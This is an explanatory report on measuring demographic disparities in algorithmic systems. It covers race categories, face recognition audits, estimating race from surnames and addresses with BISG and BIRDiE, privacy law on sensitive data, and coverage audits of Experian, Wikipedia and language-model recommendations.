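In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used records of about 418,000 emergency department visits to compare five medical risk scores across 26 detailed racial groups. They separated, for example, Indian from Chinese patients, whom US hospitals usually record as "Asian". The accuracy of the scores often varied more within a broad category than between broad categories. An auditor should therefore collect detailed labels and merge groups only when their measured rates are similar or a group is too small to give a reliable rate.

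Looking at one attribute at a time can hide just as much. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), which tested commercial software that classified faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin type. These were the shares of faces that each company's software got wrong:

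| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software was wrong on 6.3% of all faces. Its error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, so an audit of gender or skin type alone would have reported an error rate about half that for darker-skinned women. Face++ was equally accurate for darker- and lighter-skinned men, so its skin-type gap was entirely among women.

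In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products named in the first audit and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen quickly, to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that public naming drove the improvements, although two companies are a small comparison group.

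NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, matching faces to identities. In *Demographic Effects* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found that for many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. False matches were generally more common for women than for men, and for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms developed in China made few false matches on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explain part of the gap.

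### Skin tone instead of race

Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type because people of the same race can look very different and racial categories vary between countries. Skin tone is also closer to what a camera records. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It has six types, based on how easily a person burns and tans, and its early versions covered only white skin.

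The Fitzpatrick scale is a poor measure of skin colour. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, measured volunteers' skin with an instrument and found that Fitzpatrick type predicted the readings poorly. Estimates of skin tone from photographs were also unreliable, because differences in lighting and cameras made the same person look lighter in some pictures than in others.

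In 2022, Google released an alternative skin tone scale, designed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, with ten shades and a wider range of darker tones. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) found that trained raters' Monk scale ratings largely matched an expert's, even for difficult images. But raters from different parts of the world disagreed systematically, so the researchers recommend collecting several ratings for each image, from raters in several regions.

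Skin tone cannot replace race in every image audit. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, digitally changed the skin tone of faces and found that skin tone did not drive the gender classification errors on darker-skinned women. Their evidence pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks. An auditor who recorded only skin tone would find the gap but might attribute it to the wrong feature. Skin tone also does not help audit decisions based on names, language or address.

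### When official categories change

Racial categories also change over time, and a revision can make a gap appear to grow or shrink even if the platform hasn't changed. In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets standards for federal statistics, merged its separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one. The combined question encourages people to choose every option that applies and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category (OMB, 2024). The old standard counted people of that background as white.

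Suppose an audit covers 600 people who were "white" under the old standard, including 30 of Middle Eastern or North African background, whom the new standard counts separately. If a system makes errors on 20% of those 30 and on 5% of the other 570, its error rate for white people is 5.75% under the old categories and 5% under the new ones. The reported rate for white people falls even though the system hasn't changed, and the audit now reports the 20% rate separately.

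An auditor can undo this change by adding the 30 people back to the white group. The merged question is harder to reverse because someone who chooses only "Hispanic" can't be assigned to one of the old racial categories. The best remedy is to ask a sample of people both versions, measure how their answers change, and report both sets of rates for at least one year. A platform that has adopted the new question also can't calculate coverage by simply dividing its counts by census counts from the old one.

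How widely the US government will use the new standard is uncertain. It remains in effect, but OMB (2025) moved the deadline for federal agencies to comply from March to September 2029. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported in December that officials were considering not using the new categories. The Census Bureau has dropped its plan to add the combined question to its yearly American Community Survey in 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

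In September 2026, the bureau went further and proposed not asking about race or ethnicity in the 2030 census. The Insights Association, a market research trade body that opposes the plan, notes in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* that this would be the first census since 1790 without such data. It was still a proposal in mid-November, when Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, summarised warnings that it would weaken the denominators used to calculate birth, death and disease rates. Audits of coverage by race would have the same problem and would have to rely on ageing 2020 counts or smaller surveys.

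### Legal limits on sensitive data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and certain other traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not on the list. The rule also applies to guesses about someone's race, since the EU's highest court held in 2022 that it covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

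A new exception covers some audits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. It lets companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring tools, use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet all of these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
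- technical limits restrict reuse, and the company applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

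The article replaced a narrower provision that applied only to developers of high-risk systems. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems. They may rely on it only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and the article does not oblige them to look for such biases. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the data be "necessary", but the Council and Parliament insisted on "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A separate proposal to amend EU data and privacy rules was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

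The ban on access by other parties makes outside audits difficult. A platform that relies on Article 4a apparently cannot give an independent auditor individual race labels, though it could share the four outcome counts for each group. A design like Airbnb's, in which an outside partner assigns the labels, might be unlawful unless the partner counts as part of the company's own operation. Because of the deletion rule, a company that wants to repeat the audit a year later should keep the group totals and may have to collect new labels.

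US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but federal credit rules have long barred lenders from asking about it for most other consumer loans. An auditor checking a credit card company for racial gaps therefore usually has to estimate each person's race.

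## Estimating disparities when group membership is not recorded

An auditor without race labels can often estimate race from names and addresses, because both vary with race in the United States. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Researchers studying health disparities developed it, and US regulators adopted it to check for racial gaps in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on it in a $98 million settlement with the car-loan company Ally in 2013.

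That case was controversial, partly because studies of mortgage data, which do record applicants' race, found that BISG could exaggerate racial gaps. Later studies found that it can also understate them. Most of the problems arise when the auditor uses BISG's probabilities to estimate the gap between groups.

### How BISG works

BISG combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group's national population that lives in each small area. For each group, the auditor multiplies the two:

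probability of group ∝ (share of people with this surname who are in the group) × (share of the group who live in this area)

Dividing each product by the sum of the products makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Here is an invented example:

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Residents of this area per 100,000 of the group nationally | 4 | 1 | 2 |
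| Product | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product ÷ 2.0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Based on surname alone, this person is probably white. The address makes it more likely that they are Black. The second row is not the area's racial make-up, because multiplying that by the surname figures would count group size twice. Both reflect how large each group is nationally.

The calculation assumes that surname and place are independent given race, meaning that among people of the same race, surname does not help predict where someone lives. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that broad categories break this assumption. "Asian" covers people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The assumption also fails because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

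The probabilities must also be calibrated for the people in the audit, and a platform's users may not resemble the general population. If Black residents are half as likely as their neighbours to use a platform, a BISG probability of 0.8 that someone is Black should be 0.67 among its users. Mistakes in the census counts also distort the probabilities.

BISG is much better at estimating the make-up of a large group than at labelling individuals. McCartan and colleagues tested it on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race that voters report. The most likely race under BISG was correct for at most 79.6% of voters, while labelling everyone white would have been correct for 71%. In *lBISG* (2026), Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai estimated the white share of Florida's voters in two ways. Giving each voter their most likely race overstated the share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging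 the probabilities understated it by 1.4.

### Three ways to estimate a gap

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, half of them Black. BISG gives 500 users a 0.8 probability of being Black and the other 500 a 0.2 probability, and both probabilities are calibrated. The platform's filter wrongly removes a post from 30% of Black users and 10% of other users, and the risk depends on race alone.

The auditor doesn't know each user's race, only the estimated probability that the user is Black. Among the 500 users with a probability of 0.8, the filter has made errors on 130 (30% of the 400 Black users plus 10% of the 100 others), or 26%. Among the 500 with a probability of 0.2, it has made errors on 70, or 14%.

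| Estimator | Black users | Other users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by probability | 23.6% | 16.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sorting at 0.5 | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Regression on probability | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Truth | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

*Weighting* counts a user with a 0.8 probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black user and 0.2 of another user. The estimated rate for Black users is (0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 70) ÷ 500 = 23.6%. This is too low because wrongly losing a post is evidence that a user is Black, and weighting ignores that evidence. In the first half, 120 of the 130 users who wrongly lost a post are Black, or 92%, but weighting counts only 80% of them as Black. In the other half, 43% of such users are Black, but weighting counts only 20% of them as Black.

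*Sorting* treats everyone whose probability of being Black is above 0.5 as Black and everyone else as not Black. One person in five is then in the wrong group, so each group's measured rate mixes the true rates of 30% and 10%. Chasalow and colleagues show that when the outcome does not depend on people's names once race and place are known, sorting by most likely race shrinks the gap within each area by a fraction equal to the sum of the two groups' shares of misplaced people. Here that fraction is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the 20-point gap shrinks by 8 points to 12.

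*Regression* fits a straight line to the outcome rates at each estimated probability that a user is Black. The rate rises by 12 points as the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which is equivalent to 20 points from 0 to 1. The line gives a rate of 10% at a probability of 0 and 30% at a probability of 1. This works because, if the outcome rate depends only on race, the rate in any set of users is 10% plus 20 points times the share who are Black.

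With two groups, the weighted gap equals the regression gap multiplied by the variance of the probabilities and divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. In the example, that factor is 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36, so the regression gap of 20 corresponds to a weighted gap of 0.36 × 20 = 7.2. The two estimates agree only when every probability is 0 or 1 or the gap is zero, and they differ more as the probabilities become less certain.

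### When the regression is wrong

Now suppose the filter treats users in the same area alike but misreads slang that is common in some areas. It wrongly removes posts from 26% of users with a 0.8 probability of being Black and 14% of those with a 0.2 probability, whatever their actual race. Then 23.6% of Black users and 16.4% of others lose a post, a true gap of 7.2 points. Weighting now gives exactly the right answer, while the regression still gives 20 points, almost three times the true gap. The auditor would see the same data in this case as in the previous one.

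Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) prove in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that the regression is unbiased if the probabilities are calibrated and vary enough, and if the outcome is independent of surname and place once race is known. Neighbourhood effects break the last condition. They cite Pace's simulation of loan fees, in which the regression appeared unbiased when the lender set the fee by race, but was clearly biased when the fee depended on the neighbourhood's income.

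Sometimes the regression gives an obviously wrong answer. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points. Assigning each applicant to the majority group in their neighbourhood gives a gap of 100 points, while the regression gives 250, which is impossible. If the regression had instead given 20 points, the error would not be obvious from the result.

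One remedy is to estimate race from surname alone, which makes neighbourhood effects matter less but the estimates noisier. Fisher and colleagues combined this with starting probabilities that varied by applicants' income and tested it on partly simulated data based on Los Angeles mortgage applications. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 using weighting and standard starting probabilities.

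### Predicting the direction of the error

Chen and colleagues worked out what determines the error in weighting. For each group, the estimated rate differs from the true rate by

−(average covariance between group membership and outcome, among people with the same name and place) ÷ (group's share of the population)

In the first version of the filter example, Black users lose posts more often than other users with the same BISG probability. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.032 in both halves, and dividing it by 0.5 gives an error of 6.4 points. Weighting therefore puts the Black rate at 23.6% instead of 30%, and the rate for other users 6.4 points too high.

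An auditor can use this formula without knowing anyone's race if there is good reason to believe that members of one group do worse than their neighbours of other races. Weighting then understates the gap. It overstates the gap if a policy favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and estimates it correctly if neighbours fare equally whatever their race.

The error in sorting is harder to predict because it also depends on differences between places. People who live mostly among their own group may fare differently from members of the same group elsewhere, and sorting tends to keep people from the most segregated places. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, estimating race from location only. Weighting understated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, because most people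 lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Sorting overstated them, because Black and Hispanic applicants in the most segregated areas had the lowest approval rates.

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63% and generally overstated the gaps by more. Chen and colleagues warn that this does not make a low cutoff better, since the error at 0.5 was smaller only because two opposing errors happened to offset each other. Auditors who try several cutoffs should therefore report the results for all of them.

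### What the data can settle

The two versions of the filter example produce the same data from different true gaps, so an auditor cannot determine the true gap from the data. The same problem usually arises when an auditor has one dataset with names, places and outcomes and another with names, places and race, but nothing that links race to outcomes. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that, except under very strong conditions, many different gaps fit both datasets. They argue that auditors should calculate the whole range of gaps that fit, and show how to do so for true positive and true negative rates as well as for simple outcome rates.

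In the filter example, 130 of the wronged users have a 0.8 probability of being Black. Only 100 users with that probability are non-Black, so between 30 and 130 of these wronged users are Black. Of the 70 wronged users with a probability of 0.2, between 0 and 70 are Black. The filter therefore wronged between 30 and 200 of the 500 Black users, and the gap could be anywhere from 40 percentage points against Black users to 28 points in their favour.

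Better predictions of race narrow the range quickly. If BISG gave every user a probability of being Black of either 0.95 or 0.05, and the true rates were still 30% and 10%, the same reasoning would put the gap between 8 and 28 points, with Black users worse off across the whole range. The auditor could then be confident that a gap exists without knowing its exact size.

Auditors can also narrow the range by assuming the direction of two relationships. Weighting gives a lower bound on the gap if, among people with the same BISG probability, Black people have the outcome at least as often as others. Regression gives an upper bound if, among people of the same race, those with higher probabilities of being Black have the outcome at least as often as those with lower ones. If both assumptions hold, the true gap in the filter example is between 7.2 and 20 points. Both are empirical assumptions,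 but they are much weaker than assuming that neighbourhood has no effect.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They found that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't collect taxpayers' race and so can't use race to select people for audit.

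### BIRDiE

McCartan and colleagues aim for a single estimate with a weaker assumption than the simple regression needs. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Among white voters in one county, for example, people called Smith should be as likely to be Democrats as people called Thomas. The method allows both race and place to affect the outcome directly.

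BIRDiE therefore compares people with different surnames within the same area. If people whose surnames suggest they are Black have more posts removed than their neighbours, the method attributes the difference to race. It starts with the BISG probabilities and a guess at each group's outcome rate, then repeats two steps until the answers stop changing:

1. It updates each person's probabilities in light of their outcome. With rates of 30% and 10%, a user with a probability of 0.8 who lost a post moves up to 0.92, and one who did not moves down to 0.76.
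2. It recalculates each group's rate in each area by weighting with the updated probabilities.

Weighting is now correct because the probabilities take the outcome into account. In the filter example, weighting gives 30% and 10%. Since some areas contain few members of a group, one version of BIRDiE also uses data from other areas.

The North Carolina voter file is a demanding test because party registration differs so much by race. In a random sample of a million voters, Black voters were 54.6 points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Weighting estimated the gap at 24.1 points, less than half its actual size, and sorting estimated it at 32.5. Two versions of BIRDiE came closer, at 47.9 and 48.5, but still underestimated the gap by 6 to 7 points.

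The BIRDiE assumption fails when surnames affect the outcome directly, for example when landlords reject applicants with foreign-sounding surnames. It can also fail when a broad category covers people with different backgrounds. McCartan and colleagues tested the second possibility by sorting surnames into nine groups by likely origin and adding the groups to the model. Estimated registration rates changed by only one percentage point on average, and by 3.6 at most.

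The choice of estimator depends largely on what information the decision-maker had. If a manager reviewing paper applications knows only names and addresses, race can affect the decision only through them, and weighting on both is correct. The same is true of an algorithm whose inputs are all included in the race estimate. Few platforms meet this condition, because their systems also use behaviour, text or photographs, which can vary with race among people with the same name and address.

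### Error rates need an extra step

Measuring a false positive rate is harder than measuring how often a filter removes posts, because the denominator contains only harmless posts. Suppose 30% of Black users' posts and 10% of other users' posts break the rules, and everyone posts equally often. Among users with a BISG probability of 0.8, the share of harmless posts that come from Black users is (0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 76%. An auditor who uses 0.8 for these harmless posts therefore has the wrong probability, regardless of which posts the filter removes.

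McCartan and colleagues offer two solutions. The auditor can treat the combination of truth and decision as a single outcome with four values, estimate how often each value occurs in each group, and divide to get the error rates. Or the auditor can first estimate how often each group breaks the rules, use those estimates to update the probabilities of group membership, and then study the filter with the updated probabilities. The second approach suits cases with many categories.

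Both require surname to be uninformative about the truth as well as the decision. This requirement also limits weighting for algorithms that see only name and address. Their decisions can depend on race only through name and address, but whether a decision is wrong also depends on the truth, which can depend on race in other ways.

### Tests against other information about race

In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Southerland and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of inferring race, using Uber users who had reported their own. Every method misclassified many people, but the inferred labels still generally revealed gaps in the right direction. Crude labels can therefore help an auditor find out whether a gap exists, though its size is much less certain.

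Fisher and colleagues cite a study by Greenwald and colleagues (2023) of small business loan applications made through Lendio, an online marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. The estimated racial gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points when weighted with BISG probabilities and 2.3 when weighted with probabilities based on images. The change in the source of the probabilities alone made the BISG estimate about two-fifths smaller. The image-based benchmark relies on estimates of race as it appears in images, so the comparison doesn't show how far either figure is from a gap based on self-reported race.

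Regulators often want to know whether a gap remains after accounting for legitimate differences such as credit history. Analysts commonly test this with a regression that includes those factors and each person's inferred race as a category. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that each category's coefficient then mixes the true effects for everyone placed in that category. This mixing is another form of the sorting error, and using categories this way differs from running the regression on the probabilities themselves. On its own, the mixing tends to pull estimated gaps towards zero, even when most labels are correct.

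Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums in their postcodes. Errors in inferred race varied with each postcode's racial make-up and economic conditions, and remained correlated with premiums after the usual controls. Premium gaps estimated from inferred race could therefore be larger or smaller than those based on self-reported race. This matters for insurance regulation because Colorado's draft testing rules and guidance in New York both cover inferring race when insurers do not have it.

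### Groups and countries without name tables

BISG depends on a table of surnames by race, which the US Census Bureau publishes only for common surnames and a few broad groups. Most countries have no such table. Chasalow and colleagues replace the table with a list of typical names for each group, which experts or a language model can write.

A list of names alone is a poor guide to group membership. For example, a language model's list of Asian surnames includes "Lee", but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. The method therefore uses the lists to group similar names into clusters, then uses geography to estimate what share of each demographic group has names in each cluster. Suppose 17% of residents have names in a cluster in an area that is 80% group X, and 8% do in an area that is 20% group X. If names are independent of place within each group, 20% of group X and 5% of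 everyone else have such names, because 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. With many areas, a regression does the same calculation.

In tests on Florida and North Carolina voters, the probabilities were about as accurate and well calibrated as those from BISG, and gave nearly identical estimates of the gaps between groups when combined with BIRDiE. The method also worked well on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census and on religious sects in Lebanon's 2018 voter file. An auditor could use it to compare Indian and Chinese users if the area figures separate the two groups or the name lists are good enough to compensate. It still assumes that names and places are independent, which may be hard to defend where families of the same sect have lived in the same villages for generations.

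### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn uses BISG to test its own ranking and recommendation systems because the 6% of US members who have reported their race are not representative of its US membership. Weighting with BISG probabilities suggests that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members hold senior jobs. An earlier analysis of only the members who reported their race found 34.6% and 33.4%.

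Osoba and colleagues describe how two teams calculate disparities without either team seeing a member's identity, estimated race and test results together. The responsible AI team holds the race data, and a product team holds the results of the system under test.

1. The responsible AI team randomly changes about 5% of the self-reports, so that no one can be sure a particular record is true. It combines them with BISG probabilities and blurs any probability above 82.5%, which stops the self-reports from standing out.
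2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without seeing the IDs, which they then delete.
3. The product team encrypts its test results with a scheme that allows others to add them up, or multiply them by known numbers, without reading them.
4. The responsible AI team multiplies the encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up for each group.
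5. The product team decrypts only the group totals, which a random factor disguises, and divides them to get each group's rate. The factor cancels out in the division.

The system never assigns a member to a single race, and both teams delete individual records afterwards. The system repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data to show how much the results could vary by chance.

LinkedIn has published two measurements. The first checked whether a system that ranks members required people from historically marginalised groups (Black, Hispanic and Native American members) to be more relevant than the people ranked just above them. It found no significant sign of this in the top six ranks. The second compared the quality of recommendations for viewers in six racial and ethnic groups, and the uncertainty intervals for all the groups overlapped. Every group's quality score was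 below 80% of the score for the full test population. Osoba and colleagues think these low scores are probably because the measurement excluded members outside the US and in some states with strict privacy laws.

These results are weak evidence that no gaps exist. LinkedIn uses weighting, which understates a gap whenever one group does worse than others with similar names and addresses. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose BISG probabilities don't clearly favor one group pull measured gaps towards zero, and that their intervals don't account for uncertainty in those probabilities. The test of the member-ranking system also merged several groups to get enough cases, so it could miss a gap affecting only one of them.

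LinkedIn could compute a regression estimate as well as a weighted one under encryption, because both are sums of outcomes multiplied by known numbers. Its responsible AI team could calculate the numbers for the regression estimate from the probabilities it already holds. Reporting both estimates would show readers how much the answer depends on the assumption. For two groups, the estimates would also give a lower and an upper bound wherever the two assumptions about direction are reasonable.

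LinkedIn's "false positive rate" for a group is also misleadingly named, because it divides the group's wrong flags by all of its members, including those the system should have flagged.

Meta also uses BISG to adjust who sees certain ads. Outside auditors of ad platforms usually get only totals for each ad, with no individual records to weight, so they need a different correction.

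## Measuring coverage against an outside list or count

Once an auditor has defined the groups and has a way to label their members, they can measure coverage against a reference population. If the reference is a list of named people, the auditor can look up each person and count how many appear on the platform. If it provides only totals, such as the number of residents in each town, the auditor divides the platform's count for each place by the outside count and checks whether the ratio varies with the demographics of its residents.

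Looking up people from an outside list on the platform gives each group's coverage directly, but few platforms let outsiders search for individuals. Totals for an area are easier to get and reveal nothing about any one person, but they measure the coverage of places, so an auditor can't tell from them which residents the platform misses.

### Looking up voters in Experian's records

Until April 2021, Experian ran a self-service website where marketers could upload a file of names and addresses and buy more details about each person, such as age or income. Kaplan and colleagues used it to audit the company from outside. North Carolina publishes its voter roll, including each voter's name, address, age, and self-reported race and ethnicity, so the researchers could check the birth years Experian sold them while buying only information that was already public.

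They drew 8,930 voters at random from each of four groups (35,720 in all), with the same number from each age band in every group. They uploaded the voters' names and addresses, but not their birth dates, to Experian and paid about $518 for the birth years. Experian also returned weaker matches to the household or the area, so they counted a voter as covered only if Experian marked the record as a match to that person. They counted an age as correct only if Experian labelled it exact and it was within a year of the age on the voter roll.

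| | No match | Wrong age | Correct age | Wrong among matched voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 17% | 64% | 21% |
| Black | 21% | 20% | 59% | 25% |
| Asian | 22% | 23% | 55% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 23% | 51% | 31% |

The first three columns are shares of all voters in each group, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding. The last column is the share of matched voters whose age was wrong. Hispanic voters were 1.5 times as likely as white voters to have no match. Wrong ages were 6 percentage points more common for Hispanic voters than for white voters when measured among all voters, and 10 points more common when measured among matched voters only.

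The strict definition of a correct age produced about half of these errors. When Kaplan and colleagues also accepted ages that Experian had labelled as estimates, the error rate among matched voters fell to about 16% for Hispanic voters and 12% for white voters. When they also accepted ages up to four years off, and then household and area matches, the share with no match fell to 18% for Hispanic voters and 9% for white voters. The difference was still 9 points, but the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2. Looser matching also makes it more likely that Experian attached someone else's record to the voter. An auditor should therefore report results under several definitions, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

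Because every group had the same mix of ages, age cannot explain the gaps in the table. But it also means that 27% is not the share of all Hispanic voters whom Experian misses. Experian matched 65% of white voters aged 18 to 25 and nearly 90% of white voters in their late thirties or older. Non-white voters in North Carolina tend to be younger than white voters, so the gaps across the whole electorate are probably wider than the gaps the audit found.

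Experian's accuracy also varied widely by age and place within each group. It had the correct age for 32% of Hispanic voters under 26 and 80% of white voters over 57. It had the correct age for 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest postcodes and 67% of white voters in the least poor ones.

To separate these factors, Kaplan and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict whether Experian's record was missing or wrong from the voter's race and ethnicity, age, sex, and the poverty rate in their postcode. For a white man of average age in a postcode with average poverty, the risk was 40%. Being Hispanic was associated with 83% higher odds, which they describe as an 83% higher risk. Multiplying odds of 40 to 60 by 1.83 gives 1.22 to 1, which is a risk of 55%. The same conversion gives 51% for Asian voters and 46% for Black voters.

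Poverty, age and sex therefore do not fully account for the gaps. However, poverty was measured by postcode, so income differences between neighbours could still explain part of what remains. The model also predicted individual cases poorly: given one well-represented voter and one badly represented voter, it ranked them correctly only 63% of the time.

The audit covered one broker, one state and one marketing product. The law requires Experian to keep marketing data separate from the data behind its credit, housing and employment reports, so the results are not direct evidence about those reports. Identity checks can draw on marketing data, and a vaccination site that used Experian to verify identities had turned some people away, but the researchers could not get access to the verification service. They tried to repeat the audit at Equifax, which refused access once they explained their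 purpose.

Experian objected that voter rolls can be out of date. Kaplan and colleagues replied that they had used only active registrations, and that errors in the roll would lower Experian's apparent accuracy without creating gaps between groups. The second point is true only if the roll is equally accurate for every group. If members of one group move more often, more of them will fail to match because the roll lists an old address.

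Experian's other correction was more damaging and led the researchers to remove an analysis. An early draft had used a mailing-list tool that seemed to count the individuals who fitted a description, but Experian explained that it effectively counted households with at least one such adult. Before dividing one count by another, an auditor should confirm that both are counts of the same thing.

### Choosing whom the list should contain

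Experian aims to cover adults generally, so a voter roll is a reasonable list. Wikipedia aims to cover notable people, and the choice of list can reverse the result. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar. They listed all 5,825 tenured and tenure-eligible biology professors at 146 leading US research universities and searched English Wikipedia by hand for each professor's biography. They found one for 197 of the 2,104 women (9.4%) and 278 of the 3,721 men (7.5%).

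Women are 41% of the professors with Wikipedia biographies, which is below their share of the population (half) but above their share of professors (36%). The comparison with the population includes the effects of the hiring and promotion decisions that made most professors men, while the comparison with professors isolates what happens on Wikipedia.

Men were better covered than women until 2018, and women have been better covered since 2022. Volunteers from Women in Red, a project that writes biographies of women, seem to have caused much of the change, since they created 78 of the 163 biographies of women added since 2015. The figures for earlier years are less reliable because the list leaves out anyone who had retired or left by 2024.

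Auditors can also narrow the comparison to people with similar achievements. In *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, Venus (2024) found that women economists were 53% less likely than men to have an entry, but only 9% less likely after adjusting for proxies for Wikipedia's notability rules. The 9% gap is better for judging editors' choices, while the 53% gap better describes what readers see. But the 9% gap may understate unfairness, because the adjustment treats publications and citations as neutral measures. According to Dolan, women in academia typically have heavier teaching loads and fewer research resources, which can reduce how much they publish.

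*The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. The biology result is an exception, but perhaps not the only one. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany in which women in science and technology were also more likely than their male colleagues to have a biography.

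Without a list, an auditor can only compare the make-up of the entries with the make-up of some population. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) did this for the 6.5 million people in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Among those with a recorded gender, 28.7% were women. Other attributes were recorded too rarely for a useful comparison, with ethnicity given for only 1.2% of people and sexual orientation for 0.2%. Three-quarters of the people with a recorded orientation were not heterosexual, mostly because of which orientations editors think worth recording.

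Missing labels also affect Kronk's figures on birthplace. Of the birthplaces Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with 27.4% worldwide. Another 508,000 people had a recorded birthplace that Kronk could not classify, for example because the entry lacked coordinates, which may be more common for villages than for cities. If all of those birthplaces were rural, the rural share would be 23.6%. The shortfall from the worldwide figure could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 25 percentage points, before counting the 64% of people with no recorded birthplace.

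### Missing from the data, or present and never chosen

A system can also hold a record and never show it. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five language models for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. The researchers posed as 320 types of user, who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby, and matched the answers to a database of real venues. On average, the models never named 94.2% of a neighbourhood's real venues. Coverage was slightly worse where venues had fewer visits and fewer Yelp reviews. Of the venues the models named, 31.1% matched nothing in the database.

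The researchers then gave each model a list of 100 real venues from the neighbourhood and told it to pick ten. The models stopped inventing venues but still never picked 41.5% of the listed ones. A model choosing at random would have picked almost every venue at least once over 320 requests. Lack of data therefore explains only part of the coverage gap, and giving a platform better data may not close it. Adding web search to one model lowered coverage in three of the five cities.

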